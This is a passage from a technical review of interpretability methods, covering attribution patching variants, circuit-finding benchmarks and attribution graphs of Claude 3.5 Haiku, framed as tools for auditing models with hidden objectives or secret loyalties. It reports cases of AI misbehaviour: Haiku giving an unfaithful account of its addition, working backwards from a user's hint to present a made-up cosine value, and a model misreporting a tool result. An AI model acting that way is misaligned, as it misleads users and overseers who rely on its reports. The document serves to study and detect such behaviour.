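The choice of prompts and logits limits what the method can find. Both prompts call for a name, so the components that detect this behave similarly in both runs, and swapping their activations changes little. The logit difference also cancels any effect that favours both names equally. These choices make the result easier to interpret, but it doesn't show how the model recognises the task.

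The direction of the swap matters too. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, copying one head's clean activation into the corrupted run restores the answer, but copying its corrupted activation into the clean run doesn't change it. If both heads are necessary, the first swap doesn't restore the answer, and the second makes it wrong.

### Estimating every swap from three passes

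Activation patching needs a new forward pass for each component. If each component is a single neuron at a single token position, patching them all on a 1,024-token prompt takes 2.7 billion forward passes in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

Attribution patching replaces the swap with gradient × input, using the other prompt's activation as the baseline. If m is the logit difference in the corrupted run, as a function of one component's activation a, then

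$$m(a_{\text{clean}}) - m(a_{\text{corrupted}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

For example, suppose a component outputs two numbers, (1, 2) in the corrupted run and (1.5, 1) in the clean run, and the gradient is (2, −1). The changes are 0.5 and −1, so the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 2.

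One forward pass on each prompt provides all the activations, and one backward pass from m on the corrupted prompt provides all the gradients. After that, each component needs only a subtraction and a multiplication. For 10,000 components, activation patching takes 10,000 forward passes plus the two initial runs, while attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, about as much computation as four forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching reduces computation 30,000-fold when testing every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

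On GPT-2 Small, the estimates were good for the attention heads and most layers' outputs, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. Swapping the whole stream is a large change, and layer normalisation then rescales the stream according to its size, so a linear approximation is inaccurate. The first MLP seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings, and there may be no meaningful halfway point between the embeddings of two words.

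Nanda recommends the method for generating hypotheses. A researcher can rank all the components by their estimates and then run real swaps on the top 100, which takes about as much compute as 104 forward passes in total. The swaps show which of those 100 estimates were too high. But a component with a large effect and an estimate near zero never reaches the top 100, so the researcher doesn't test it.

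### Saturated attention and effects that cancel

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of these misses. They patched in the opposite direction, copying corrupted activations into the clean run, so their gradients come from the clean prompt.

One cause is how attention works. At each position, a head computes a query, along with a key and a value for every position it can draw on. The dot product of the query and a key is that position's attention score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values.

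When one attention score is far above the rest, its weight is almost 1 and barely responds to small changes in the scores. For example, if there are two positions and the first one's score is 8 higher, its weight is 0.9997. Swapping in a key that makes the scores equal lowers that weight to 0.5. But the slope at the starting point is only about 0.0003, so the gradient estimate of the fall is 8 × 0.0003, or less than 0.003, which is under 1% of the actual fall.

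The fix calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. In the example, it multiplies the attention weight's true change, −0.5, by the gradient with respect to that weight. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Attribution patching can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects on the output nearly cancel. The direct effect passes through the residual stream to the final logits, and the indirect effect comes from changing what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.975 = 0.025, a twentieth of the true value.

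GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the model has 11 layers and the whole indirect effect goes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other nine gives 0.025. GradDrop divides the sum by 10, one less than the number of layers, to make up for the zero. The result, about 1.02, is twice the true effect, but the component now ranks high enough for someone to check it.

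Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both repairs AtP\*. They tested it on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters by counting the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Ordinary attribution patching needed fewer passes than the alternatives, which included swapping random groups of components, and AtP\* needed fewer still. On a pair of prompts about which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in, the attention repair accounted for most of the improvement for attention components. GradDrop raised the ranking of several MLP neurons that the original method had ranked far too low.

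Cancellation explains only some of the cases where GradDrop helps. Of the three neurons that GradDrop helped most, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if most of the direct effect cancels. The third had no direct effect to cancel. GradDrop also helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because a cancellation on one pair often doesn't occur on another.

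AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also estimate how much it might have missed. They swap random subsets of components and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. From this they calculate an upper limit, at a confidence level such as 99%, on the effect of any component outside the top 1,024. This assumes that the effects of separate swaps roughly add up. Few attribution methods give an auditor such a limit, but this limit applies only to the chosen prompts and output.

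### From components to connections

A list of important components doesn't show how they work together, so researchers look for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that carry out a task. Each component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so one can change what component j receives from component i without changing what i sends to other components. This swaps the value carried by a single connection, or edge.

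Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of every such swap. In edge attribution patching, the score of an edge is

$$(a_i - a'_i) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_j},$$

where $a_i$ and $a'_i$ are component i's outputs on the two prompts and $h_j$ is component j's input. The edges with the k largest absolute scores form the circuit. This still takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and Syed and colleagues found that it outperformed the existing automated methods, which carry out real swaps.

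The method fails completely when m is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and the original predictions, which is a popular choice. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero before any change. The backward pass therefore computes gradients at a minimum, where they are all zero, so every edge scores zero.

Integrated gradients can make the estimates less dependent on the gradient at a single point. The usual version blends the two prompts' embeddings in several proportions, typically five, runs a forward and backward pass on each blend, and uses the average gradient in the formula above. Another version blends the activations one layer at a time, which takes more compute because the number of passes also grows with the number of layers.

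Blending the embeddings doesn't preserve the original method's guarantees for internal activations. Suppose the path has two steps. An activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first, where its gradient is 2, and stays at 1 in the second, where its gradient is 0. The usual version multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gets 1 × 1 = 1. The correct calculation multiplies each step's change by its gradient and adds the results, which gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2. Arora and colleagues point out this error but find that the two calculations seem to agree closely in practice.

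### Changing the backward rules

Averaging takes several passes. Another approach keeps the single backward pass but changes its rules, as guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation do for images. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses layer-wise relevance propagation. It multiplies the difference between the two prompts' activations by a relevance coefficient instead of the gradient used in attribution patching.

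Layer normalisation shows why this could help. It divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so doubling the whole stream leaves the result almost unchanged. The gradient in the direction of the stream itself is therefore close to zero, so with a baseline of zero, the whole stream would score about zero even though it carries all the information. RelP removes this effect by treating the divisor as a constant. It also treats attention weights as constants and halves the gradient where the model multiplies two activations together.

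The test used eight models and 100 pairs of prompts for the indirect object task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects of real swaps was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP, so the original estimates were practically useless for these components. The improvement was much smaller for attention outputs.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find sparse autoencoder latents that help Pythia-70M match verbs to their subjects. RelP's circuits preserved the behaviour about as well as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. About 100 latents accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the latents did not explain the behaviour on their own, because performance collapsed when the researchers removed the unlabelled part of the residual stream that the autoencoders failed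 to reproduce.

Treating attention weights as constants ignores every effect that goes through queries and keys. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) keeps these effects and corrects for a different problem. Suppose a head has attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the score of either the first or the second position leaves the output at 1, because the softmax moves that position's weight to the other. Removing both scores moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

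The gradient shows the same thing. If $w_j$ is the weight on position j and $g_j$ is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, then the gradient with respect to the attention score is

$$w_j \sum_k w_k (g_j - g_k).$$

The first two positions have the same g, so their difference is zero, and the third has a weight of zero. The sum is therefore zero for both important positions. Changing either score alone does nothing, so the estimate is correct and the attention repair in AtP\* can't help. Single swaps are the wrong test when two positions hold the same information.

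Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) is meant to estimate the effect of changing several attention scores together. During the backward pass, it recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more even. For example, weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07. The third position, whose value differs from the other two, now has more weight, so the gradients of the first two scores are no longer close to zero.

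GIM also treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant and halves gradients at multiplications. Halving corrects for double counting when one input reaches both factors. If x = 3, for example, a query of 4x is 12 and a key of 5x is 15. Their product is 180, so setting x to zero lowers it by 180. But gradient × input adds the effect through the query to the effect through the key, and predicts a fall of 360. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too crude for a component that contributes mostly to one of the two factors.

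They found redistribution between similar positions in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. However, accounting for this may not be the main reason that GIM works. They removed each change in turn and measured how much the prediction fell when they deleted the top-scoring words. With Gemma-2 2B on yes/no questions, the drop was 0.59 for the full method, 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the change to layer normalisation, and 0.09 without the halving.

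### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common test for the many variants. It has a public leaderboard for methods that find circuits. The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The four models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, though not every model is tested on every task.

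To test a circuit C, the benchmark runs the clean prompt and replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt. If m is the logit difference between the two answers, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}.$$

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3, and replacing everything gives −3. A circuit with a logit difference of 1.5 then has a faithfulness of (1.5 + 3) / 6 = 0.75.

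The benchmark calculates faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the results into a curve. It summarises the curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share k of the edges. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

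CPR favours circuits that perform the task strongly, while CMD favours circuits that behave like the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition using the benchmark, suggests using CMD to explain the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including an undesirable one. CMD is therefore closer to what an auditor needs.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to perform the indirect object task with a circuit they had specified in advance, so they could check the methods against the true circuit. For this model, the table shows how often a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit ranked above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. The CPR figures come from Edin and colleagues and are averages over the benchmark's ordinary models and tasks.

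| Method | Average CPR | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Information flow routes | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| GIM | 2.13 | not reported |

Information flow routes, a method that compares activation vectors without interventions, recovered the known circuit as well as integrated gradients over inputs did, but its CPR was only about a quarter as high. Evidence from one small model isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a high CPR doesn't guarantee the right circuit.

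GIM's advantage also depends on the metric. On CMD, it performed about as well as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues think GIM may be better at distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones, which matters for CPR. The usual procedure for CMD ranks edges by the absolute values of their scores, which removes this distinction.

Real swaps did not always beat the estimates. On the indirect object task, swapping each edge for real gave an excellent CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5. Edge attribution patching reached 0.15 on Qwen, and adding integrated gradients over inputs lowered this to 0.02. Real swaps are so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. Swapping edges one at a time also doesn't measure the effect of changing thousands together, which is how the benchmark tests a circuit.

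### Learning the ranking by gradient descent

Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, trains the ranking on this very test. Every component or edge has an adjustable score $s_j$, and all scores start at zero. The model's weights stay fixed. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a random pair of prompts and a random number k of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into masks between 0 and 1, using $\alpha_j = \sigma(s_j + c_k)$. Here σ is the sigmoid function $1/(1 + e^{-x})$, and the program chooses $c_k$ so that the masks add up to k.
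3. Run the clean prompt, but make each component's output a blend: $\alpha_j$ times the output it computes in this run, plus $1 - \alpha_j$ times its output on the corrupted prompt.
4. Run a backward pass and adjust the scores to raise the logit difference.

For example, suppose four components have scores of 2, 0, 0 and −2. If k is 2, the masks are 0.88, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.12. If k is 1, they fall to about 0.62, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.03. The order stays the same, and a larger k raises every mask. Larger circuits therefore contain the smaller ones, and one training run ranks the components for all sizes.

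The first training step is equivalent to gradient × input, measured in the blended run. All scores are still zero, so with N components every mask equals t = k/N. Let $G_j$ be the rate at which the logit difference changes with component j's mask. Changing the mask moves the component's output along the difference between its clean and corrupted values, so $G_j$ is that difference times the gradient with respect to that output.

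Raising $s_j$ raises its mask at a rate of t(1 − t), the slope of the sigmoid. But the masks must still add up to k, so the other masks have to fall slightly. With a step size of η, the new score is therefore

$$s_j = \eta\, t(1 - t)\,(G_j - \bar{G}),$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the average over all components. If three components have G values of 5, 1 and 0, the average is 2. With k = 1 and η = 1, their scores become 0.67, −0.22 and −0.44, which is the same order that gradient × input would give.

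The value of t varies with k. The first step, averaged over all choices of k, gives integrated gradients along the path from the corrupted run to the clean run, minus their mean and with more weight on the middle of the path. This holds for plain gradient descent, but the main experiments used Adam, a training algorithm that rescales each step. Adam's first step, with its usual settings, depends mainly on whether a component is above or below the average, and hardly on how far.

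The method uses gradients in many small steps, as training does. Once the scores have changed, the program computes new gradients with the high-ranking components mostly intact and the rest mostly swapped. If the first ranking underrated a component that matters only when others are missing, these later gradients can correct the error.

The extra computation is modest. Arora and colleagues used 500 training steps to rank whole components and 5,000 to rank edges, with one backward pass per step. On the benchmark's secret test set, the edge version had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. (GIM's 2.13 comes from the public test set, so it isn't directly comparable.)

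### What a score of 5.6 measures

A method whose circuits matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. The logit difference has no upper limit, so faithfulness can rise far above 1 at some sizes and offset low values at others. For example, a method with a faithfulness of 0 over half the range of sizes and 4 over the other half would have a CPR of 2, although none of its circuits behaved like the model.

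An average of 5.6 therefore means that the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does. They can do this by leaving out components that push towards the wrong answer, but those components are part of how the model behaves, and an auditor might want to know about them. The average distance from 1 is at least the distance between the average and 1, so the same circuits would have a CMD of at least about 4.6, compared with around 0.7 for random circuits. This doesn't make Matryoshka Attribution a poor method, since it was trained to produce circuits with a high logit difference and did so, and a different training goal would produce different circuits.

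CPR also gives most of its weight to large circuits. Circuits with at least half of the edges account for half of the range, while those with up to 1% of the edges account for a hundredth. With a random ordering, faithfulness typically stays near 0 until the circuit includes half of the edges, then rises to 1 because the final circuit is the whole model. This rise forms a triangle with a base of 0.5 and a height of 1, so a random ordering scores about 0.25 without identifying anything.

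Arora and colleagues point out both flaws and propose another measure, compactness. It records how often the right answer's logit is higher than the wrong one's, so widening the gap between them doesn't improve a circuit's score. It also measures circuit size on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight. On compactness, Matryoshka Attribution was ahead of integrated gradients for some kinds of component and slightly behind for others. It overtook integrated gradients when training used small values of k more often, but this lowered its CPR somewhat. The method is still among the best, but its lead is much smaller than the scores of 5.6 and 1.95 suggest.

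### Why a faithful circuit may not be the mechanism

A circuit can have a faithfulness of exactly 1 and still behave differently from the full model, because the score depends only on the difference between two logits. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 15 and "John" 12, and no other word exceeds 10. A circuit that gives "Mary" 5 and "John" 2 has the same logit difference of 3, so its faithfulness is 1. But if it leaves the word "the" at 10, it will continue the sentence with "the", while the full model would continue it with "Mary".

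Redundancy can also make faithfulness misleading. If the model uses two heads that can each supply the answer alone, a circuit with only one of them can still have a faithfulness of 1. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues check for this by removing the circuit and testing whether the rest of the model still performs the task. If it does, the circuit is incomplete. In GPT-2 Small, some heads take over only when an earlier head is missing. A circuit that relied on these backup heads could preserve the answer by a route that the intact model hardly uses.

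Some evidence suggests that the learned rankings reflect real mechanisms. In Llama 3.1, Matryoshka Attribution ranked the same two attention heads highly for subtraction, addition and a task about months, and earlier research had linked these heads to arithmetic. Rankings from one task also worked on several related tasks, which would be unlikely if the circuits relied only on the details of one test.

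All of these methods need a second prompt and a chosen output, which is the main difficulty for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. The prompts don't have to match closely, since Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching worked only somewhat less well on two unrelated snippets of text. But a component whose activation is the same on both prompts always scores zero, because the formula multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two activations. If a model has a secret loyalty that affects its answers to both prompts equally, the components responsible could score zero even though they influence both answers.

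## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

An attribution graph traces back from a chosen output token to the features inside the model that contributed to it, and shows how those features affected each other. It needs only one prompt, so it can include features that would be equally active on a second prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build these graphs. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

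### Replacing the MLPs

Single neurons are hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. It uses a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features play the same role as SAE latents, but unlike an SAE, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP in the computation.

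Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell),$$

where JumpReLU leaves numbers above a threshold unchanged and turns the rest into zero. The predicted MLP output adds up the contributions from all layers so far:

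$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k .$$

Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the real MLP output, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the MLPs, and its errors build up from layer to layer. For a research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. These prompts excluded cases where the original predicted the next token incorrectly or very confidently.

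### Matching the original on one prompt

That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular output, so the researchers adjust the replacement model to fit the prompt they want to study:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its activations.
2. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction.
3. Fix the attention weights, and the divisors in layer normalisation, at their stored values.

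The adjusted model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt. This match alone is not evidence that the features describe the original computation. The match would be just as exact if the transcoder's features never activated, because the error terms would then contain the entire MLP output.

### Computing the edges

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An edge from feature s to feature t has the value

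$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of s, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the gradient of t's input, before the threshold, with respect to that activation. This is gradient × input with a baseline of zero.

A backward pass from t computes the gradient, treating the MLP outputs, attention weights and divisors as constants. It therefore follows only the direct paths, which run through the residual stream and the values that attention heads copy between positions. An effect that passes through a third feature appears as two separate edges. One backward pass gives all the edges into t, so the compute needed for a full graph grows with the number of active features.

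Along these direct paths, the adjusted model only multiplies by constants and adds. The edges into a feature therefore add up to its input exactly. For example, suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.5 to an earlier token, where features A and C are active, and copies information from there to feature T:

| Source | Activation | Attention weight | Rest of the path | Edge to T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
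| A | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Error term | – | – | – | −2 |

T's input is 6 + 4 − 2 = 8. In the adjusted model, setting A to zero lowers this input by exactly 6, to 2. Even though the change is large, there is no approximation error because the slope is constant.

In the original model, A might be part of why the head attends to this token. If removing A lowers the attention weight to 0.1, C's contribution falls from 4 to 0.8. T's input is then 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and T switches off, whereas the graph predicted an input of 2. Removing A can also change the divisors and the part of the MLP output that the error term holds constant. RelP, from the previous section, also fixes the attention weights and divisors, so it ignores changes in them too.

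### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, the pruning program takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. If the output receives 6 from feature P and −2 from feature Q, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If feature R's share of the input to P is also 0.75, then R's influence on the output along this path is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

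With all the shares in a matrix M, the influence along paths of every length is

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I .$$

By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. Using absolute values keeps features that suppress the output, but it can also make two paths look important when their effects cancel.

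The researchers then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and manually group features with similar roles. The simple diagrams in the two papers show these groups.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

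In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features. These and a group of features for saying the name of a capital together promoted "Austin". Direct edges also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested the route through Texas in the original model by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting the features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but hardly affected the "say a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" group, the model gave completions that were not capitals.

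They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and collected the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the model must be able to use the state as an intermediate step. Swaps with places that are not US states sometimes needed much stronger activation, which suggests those features fitted less well into this computation.

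### A result the researchers did not expect

Anyone who thought of the Texas step could have tested for it without a graph. A rhyming poem gave a less predictable result. Haiku continued a line ending in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The graph traced this rhyme back to "rabbit" and "habit" features that were active on the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word.

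Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a line that led up to "habit". In another test, the researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 poems, and the new line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

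An auditor would hope for this kind of discovery, because the graph suggested a mechanism that the researchers had not proposed. But they had already chosen which poem and which word to explain.

### When the written reasoning differs

Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly. In the graph for "95", one path computes a rough sum, near 92, while another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute the final digit, 5. The two paths combine late in the model to give 95.

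When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same groups of features as before.

Interventions supported the idea that the model computes the last digit on a separate path. Inhibiting the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit, while the tens digit stayed the same. But inhibiting the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

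The graph therefore shows that Haiku's explanation was a poor description of how it had reached the answer, though not that the model was hiding anything. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

In a second, more worrying example, Haiku had to find cos(23423), which it cannot compute directly, and then multiply the result by 5. The user said they had worked out the problem and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated it. The graph showed that this number came from the 4 in the user's hint and the upcoming multiplication by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the hint by dividing 4 by 5. Inhibiting the features for either number moved the answer away from 0.8.

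When the researchers changed the hint, Haiku's reasoning changed to reach the new answer. In an easier problem that required the square root of 64, it got 8 whatever the hint was. An auditor could run this test without a graph. The graph also shows how the hint entered the calculation, but not why the model attended to it. Lindsey and colleagues also note that they had a clear guess about what they would find, so the example doesn't represent an audit that starts without strong suspicions.

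### How far the interventions confirm the graphs

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. The researchers change a feature's contribution over a range of layers, hold the MLP outputs in that range at the changed values, and usually keep the attention patterns fixed too. Within that range, the direct effects on other features have to match the graph, because both come from the same calculation. Longer chains of effects and changes in the final output can differ from what the graph predicts, so the change in output to "Sacramento" is better evidence for the graph than the drop in the "Texas" features.

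The tests are also better evidence for the direction of effects than for their size. Ameisen and colleagues typically changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They often had to set feature activations well below zero to change the output, perhaps because the groups captured only part of the mechanism.

For a broader check, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much the activations of later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted. They also made the same change in the adjusted model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the difference grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain.

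Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as success cases that still capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate rests on their own judgement and their choice of prompts, so an auditor's success rate could be quite different.

### What the graphs leave out

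**Attention.** Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph contains a direct edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows only that the model copied the name. It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, because the attention weights are held fixed. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B without explaining how the model picked the right option.

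**Error terms** have edges leading out but none leading in, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In one test, Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalisation. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't tell what had activated the refusal features. Transcoders probably do worst on text unlike their training data, which is a problem if a hidden behaviour responds to an unusual trigger.

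**Inactive features.** The graph includes only active features, but an output can depend on a feature staying off. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku invents an answer therefore requires explaining why the "can't answer" features are off. The paper found these features by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, so this case required a second prompt.

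Another prompt disguised a request for bomb-making instructions. Haiku spelled out the word "bomb" from the initials of other words and began to comply before refusing. The graph didn't show why the refusal came late. The researchers guessed that the model had not yet connected the word with the request for instructions. When they activated a "make a bomb" feature on that word, the model could refuse immediately, but only if they let the attention patterns change.

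**Other prompts.** A graph describes one output on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compared graphs for prompts about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups that the languages shared, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Features can be so specific that the same behaviour involves different features on different prompts.

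One alternative is to read the connections directly from the transcoder's weights, which do not depend on the prompt. The strength of the direct connection from s to t is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} d_s^\ell\Big) \cdot e_t,$$

where $d_s^\ell$ is what s writes to layer ℓ, $e_t$ is the direction that t reads, and the sum covers the layers from s up to the one before t. But many of the largest connections are between features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Giving more weight to features that are often active together removes most of these. Unfortunately, it also hides a feature that reliably switches another one off, because the two are rarely active at the same time.

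Lindsey and colleagues also made attribution graphs of a model with a planted hidden objective, but they warn against relying on the method for safety audits. They think it is very likely to miss important computations, so finding no problems would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Tracing attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address the first of these gaps. A head computes its query and key from the residual stream at two positions. If an SAE writes each stream as a sum of latents with directions $v_i$, the attention score becomes

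$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} q_i\, k_j\,(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j) + \text{terms for biases and errors},$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the latents' activations at the query and key positions, and the matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to the head. Each term is the contribution of one pair of latents. If their activations are 2 and 3 and the part in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each attention head contributes to each edge of the graph. In the original graphs, an edge could pass through heads in many layers, and the number of possible routes grew exponentially. The researchers therefore train an SAE at every layer so that each edge crosses only one layer. But edges now pass through the MLPs themselves, so they are local gradient estimates again.

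For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads gave higher attention scores to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the latents for an aunt's or uncle's name on "Sally", but only in the calculation of these heads' attention scores. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to latents that marked the correct answer, and moving these latents to another option shifted the model's choice. Error terms left it partly unclear what had activated these latents.

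When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" if the colour in the question fitted, and others did so if it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Unexpectedly, Haiku did not seem to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question.

The softmax makes attention depend on relative scores, so a head may also attend to one word because something lowered the scores of the others. Researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) approach the same problem differently in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They split the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts and attribute high scores to queries and keys that align within them.

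### Tools and use on a released model

Researchers outside Anthropic can build these graphs too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for popular open-weight models and a website for exploring the results. The library, *circuit-tracer*, calculates the edges and lets users set features to new values to test them.

The method requires a transcoder already trained for the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. After that, an experienced user can usually understand the main mechanisms in a graph within one or two hours, if the method works on the prompt.

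Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company used attribution graphs while assessing the model for release. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491. SAE latents related to deception were active, so the assessors wanted to know whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose.

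The graph showed two competing sources for the answer, the tool's output and an answer the model had computed while reading the question, before it used the tool. The model gave the earlier answer. Anthropic concluded that the number came from this earlier computation and not from an intention to deceive.

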